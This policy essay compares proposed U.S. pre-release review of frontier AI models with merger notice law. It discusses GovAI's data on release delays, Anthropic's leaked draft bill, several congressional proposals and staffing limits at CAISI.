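The main obstacle to launching models was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Those rules do not generally require a company to notify a regulator and wait before a launch. Companies seem to have held models back because they expected trouble afterward or needed time to comply. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU saw more delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and were slower to explain how they applied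 to AI. If so, the difference came more from the regulators' conduct than from the text of the law, which supports the skeptic's argument.

The EU's AI Act fits the same pattern, though weakly. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026.

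This evidence has several limits. Meta held back about 26 percent of its releases from the EU, the highest rate of the four companies, so its relations with regulators may account for much of the result. Companies also have a reason to blame the rules in public when a product isn't ready. The study includes only models that companies released somewhere, so it omits any they never launched.

The best reply to the second premise comes from American mergers too small to need antitrust notice. Companies bought fewer competitors when securities law made them disclose the purchase, even though the disclosure came after closing, with no waiting period. So public disclosure can change behavior without a review. But the antitrust agencies could still sue over those mergers, and it is not clear who would sue over an AI model.

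### Whether a court would have a standard

A judge in a merger case asks whether the deal may substantially lessen competition, and can draw on market shares, pricing evidence and more than a century of decisions. No federal statute sets how dangerous an AI model must be before someone may stop its release.

Someone could write such a standard, and Anthropic has tried. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

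That test would be hard to meet. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage over the next year has an expected damage of $2 billion, twice the draft's figure, but a judge could hardly call a 1 percent chance imminent. Merger law avoids this problem because it covers mergers whose effect "may be" to reduce competition, so the government doesn't have to show that the harm is about to happen. A comparable standard for AI would have to refer to the size of a risk, and judges would need an accepted way to estimate it from test results, which doesn't exist yet.

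According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a September Reuters report, Senate negotiators want to take a different approach and give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Courts are used to judging whether someone took reasonable care, but with a technology this new, developers could not easily predict what a court would require. In the Kolstad model, this uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care.

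Officials have already stopped a release without any such standard, by sending Anthropic the June letter, and this is the main problem for the skeptic's argument. The third premise is true of courts, but it matters less than it seems while the executive branch has other ways to act.

However, a power with no standard for its use is a crude deterrent. Developers become wary of officials without knowing which models to hold back, and a developer may decide that good relations with the White House protect it better than good safeguards.

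### How much fixes are worth

Many faults in an AI model are ones the developer doesn't want either, like those that companies fixed for government testers in 2025 without any threat. In contrast, a company that buys its only local competitor usually wants the higher prices that make the deal harmful, so a reviewer can't expect it to welcome hearing about the problem. The skeptic's view that information and fixes are a poor substitute for a veto is therefore fair for mergers, but it fits these AI faults less well.

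Testers also have better evidence than merger officials, who have to forecast from documents because nobody can try out a merger in advance. A tester can use the model itself, run the same attack a thousand times, and run it again after the developer changes the safeguards. This partly answers the usual objection to early review, that reviewers know too little, but people will still use a model in ways that no tester thought of.

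Developers will stop making voluntary fixes when the danger comes from a capability customers pay for. For example, the same ability to find software flaws makes a model useful to both defenders and attackers. Making the model safer may make it worse at its job, and a developer has much less reason to accept that from a reviewer who cannot require it.

### Recall, and use before release

Whether officials should review a project early depends on how hard it is to undo, and that varies more among AI models than among mergers. In the merger example in the section on mechanisms, a project had a 40 percent chance of doing good worth 10 a year for four years and a 60 percent chance of doing equal harm. Suppose the project is an AI model that the developer runs on its own servers, and withdrawing it costs 1. Releasing it, watching for a year and withdrawing it if it proves harmful is then worth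 9.4 on average. If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can withdraw it, so the average value of releasing it falls to −8.

Turning off a hosted model doesn't undo some harms, such as data theft or disease. If a bad model did harm of 30 in its first year instead of 10, releasing and watching would be worth −2.6, even though withdrawing the model would still cost almost nothing. Early review is therefore most useful for published weights, which the White House framework exempts, and for models that could do great damage quickly.

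Congress could also make it easier to withdraw a released model. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers of hosted models can mostly do this already, but a developer that publishes its model's weights would find it very hard to meet a strict version of that duty.

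A waiting period before release also misses accidents during a developer's own tests, like those of 2026. Merging companies get few of the benefits of their merger until it closes, but an AI developer can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside the company sees it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, both internally and externally (ARI, 2026).

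Developers can also avoid a pre-release review by using a model only internally, an option merging companies don't have. If review made release burdensome, a developer could keep its best model for its own coding and research and sell a weaker one. Officials would see fewer powerful models, and the public would be no safer from accidents inside the company. A review that begins before internal use would prevent this, but it would also intrude much more on the company's research.

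### Time, staff and a secret test

A month is a long time for an AI model, but it hardly matters to merging companies, which often expect to spend years together. GovAI's figures work out to about one release a month for each AI company, though most of those releases were not the company's most capable model. If a leading model stays ahead of its competitors for six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that lead.

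The real loss is probably less than a sixth. A developer can open its model to officials while it is still running its own tests, so the two periods overlap. If all of its competitors also wait 30 days, it falls behind only developers whom the rule doesn't cover. But if waiting did set developers back a lot, a reviewer who could extend the wait, as the SEC can in practice, would have more bargaining power. The June order's 30 days are a maximum, which would limit that power if officials kept to it, but they still asked OpenAI for a further restriction.

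Reviewers also need skills that are in short supply. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues more generally that a review binds developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It adds that with only about five leading developers, the government could perhaps test models itself faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

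More money would help, but hiring takes time. Until the office had enough people, the shortage would either delay releases or allow them without a finished review, depending on whether firms could release a model when the office hadn't responded by the deadline. The same was true of new chemicals.

The government's benchmark for choosing which models to review is classified, which makes it hard for developers to design models to avoid review but also makes the rule harder to follow. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish its framework, which officials had previewed for a selected group of companies while largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. A small developer may ask officials whether its model is covered, but it can hardly plan a year's work based on the answer.

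Officials could publish the kinds of tasks in the benchmark and the score that triggers review, and keep only the questions secret. Developers would then know roughly where they stood. Some would aim just below the threshold, but without the questions they could not do so as precisely as Nvidia did with the H20. Outsiders could also check whether models' scores cluster just below it, the same method economists used to show that companies were adjusting merger prices.

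### Who can stop a release, and what silence means

No U.S. law in force makes an AI developer wait for approval. The laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and managing severe risks. As the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, the idea behind California's law, SB 53, is that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the government can check what they disclose.

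The EU's AI Act is closer to notice without a wait. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets the threshold for "systemic risk," but it may sell the model without waiting for a reply. The Commission can later ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing.

Between June and December, proposals in Congress moved toward a veto. The Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft, included a voluntary federal testing program, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By December, three bills or drafts would have let the government block a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

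| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who could stop a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Nobody, through a release review | The developer may release |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since August | The European Commission, after the fact | The developer may release |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Not introduced; partial rewrite promised | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The developer may release |
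| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Proposed | The Commerce Department | The developer may release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary | Government testing comes first; after that, apparently, the developer may release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The regulator, by withholding approval | The developer keeps waiting |

Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

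Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, would set no binding federal safety standards. Under an earlier version that she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, private auditors called independent verification organizations would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model, even during development. But as Sexton points out, nobody would have to decide before launch whether to release the model. An auditor who missed a risk, or who wanted to keep a client, could let a release through by not reporting it.

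The SAFE AI Act would involve the government most deeply in developers' internal work. Government evaluators would work inside AI developers and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger rules.

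Most of those measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt a model. For more than a year, the Secretary could therefore stop a release before most of the testing system existed. This power would have a stronger legal basis than the June letter had, but officials would still use a good deal of their own judgment.

Anthropic's draft would do nearly the opposite. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. No other agency or official could suspend a model. That wording seems to cover export controls, and if it does, it would rule out another letter like the one in June. Hashim argues that the draft would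 leave the government less able to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead.

Anthropic's draft looks less extreme next to merger law, under which officials have for 50 years also had to persuade a judge to block a deal. Merger notices still deter companies, which shows that the power to go to court can be enough. But companies fear merger officials because they win often enough, helped by a law that lets them argue from probabilities and makes companies wait while they prepare a case. Anthropic's draft sets a stricter test for officials to meet, and it would let outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects these evaluators to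 compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

Who has to go to court also matters a lot when products age this fast. In the Senate talks, negotiators discussed letting the government block a model and leaving the developer to challenge the decision. If the case took six months, the model would probably not be worth much by the end, even if the developer won. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to sue, and a dangerous model could be in use for those six months unless the judge acted quickly. Congress faced this choice with chemicals, and in 2016 it moved the burden of suing from the government to the company.

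Six companies signed nonbinding commitments in September. On December 3, the administration and company leaders set deadlines for four of the main goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### The case for mandatory vetting, and against it

Sexton argues that the government should have to judge whether a frontier model is safe before its release, and should block any that fails. His best reason is that officials already have something close to a veto, even without such a law. He says they used it in June after a phone call about a jailbreak, without a systematic evaluation, and asks whether they would have done the same to OpenAI over a similar complaint. A statute could at least require them to treat developers alike, explain their decisions and put a time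 limit on any ban.

Sexton relies too heavily on comparisons with other products. He writes that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, but carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and regulators check afterward. Medicines are a better comparison, but he concedes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

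Loesel (2026) argues against vetting in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. His best reason is that if developers need officials' approval before they can earn revenue, officials can demand things that have nothing to do with safety. An administration might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He describes how China required platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to public AI services in 2023. Officials then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety.

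The SEC's 20-day waiting period turned into months of negotiation, which gives some support to the fear that a notice rule will become a veto. But that isn't inevitable, since the merger agencies still cannot block a deal without a judge. China is a poor guide to what an American registry would become, because it lacks courts that a company could use against the government.

In May, Loesel proposed keeping CAISI's voluntary testing and adding no new authority. Anthropic was taking part in that kind of testing when it lost its models in June, so voluntary testing did not protect it from the leverage he worries about. A statute of the kind Sexton wants might not protect companies either, if it left the decision with the Commerce Secretary, who sent the June letter. Requiring officials to persuade a judge would limit that leverage more than either proposal, but it would also make them slower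 to stop a dangerous model.
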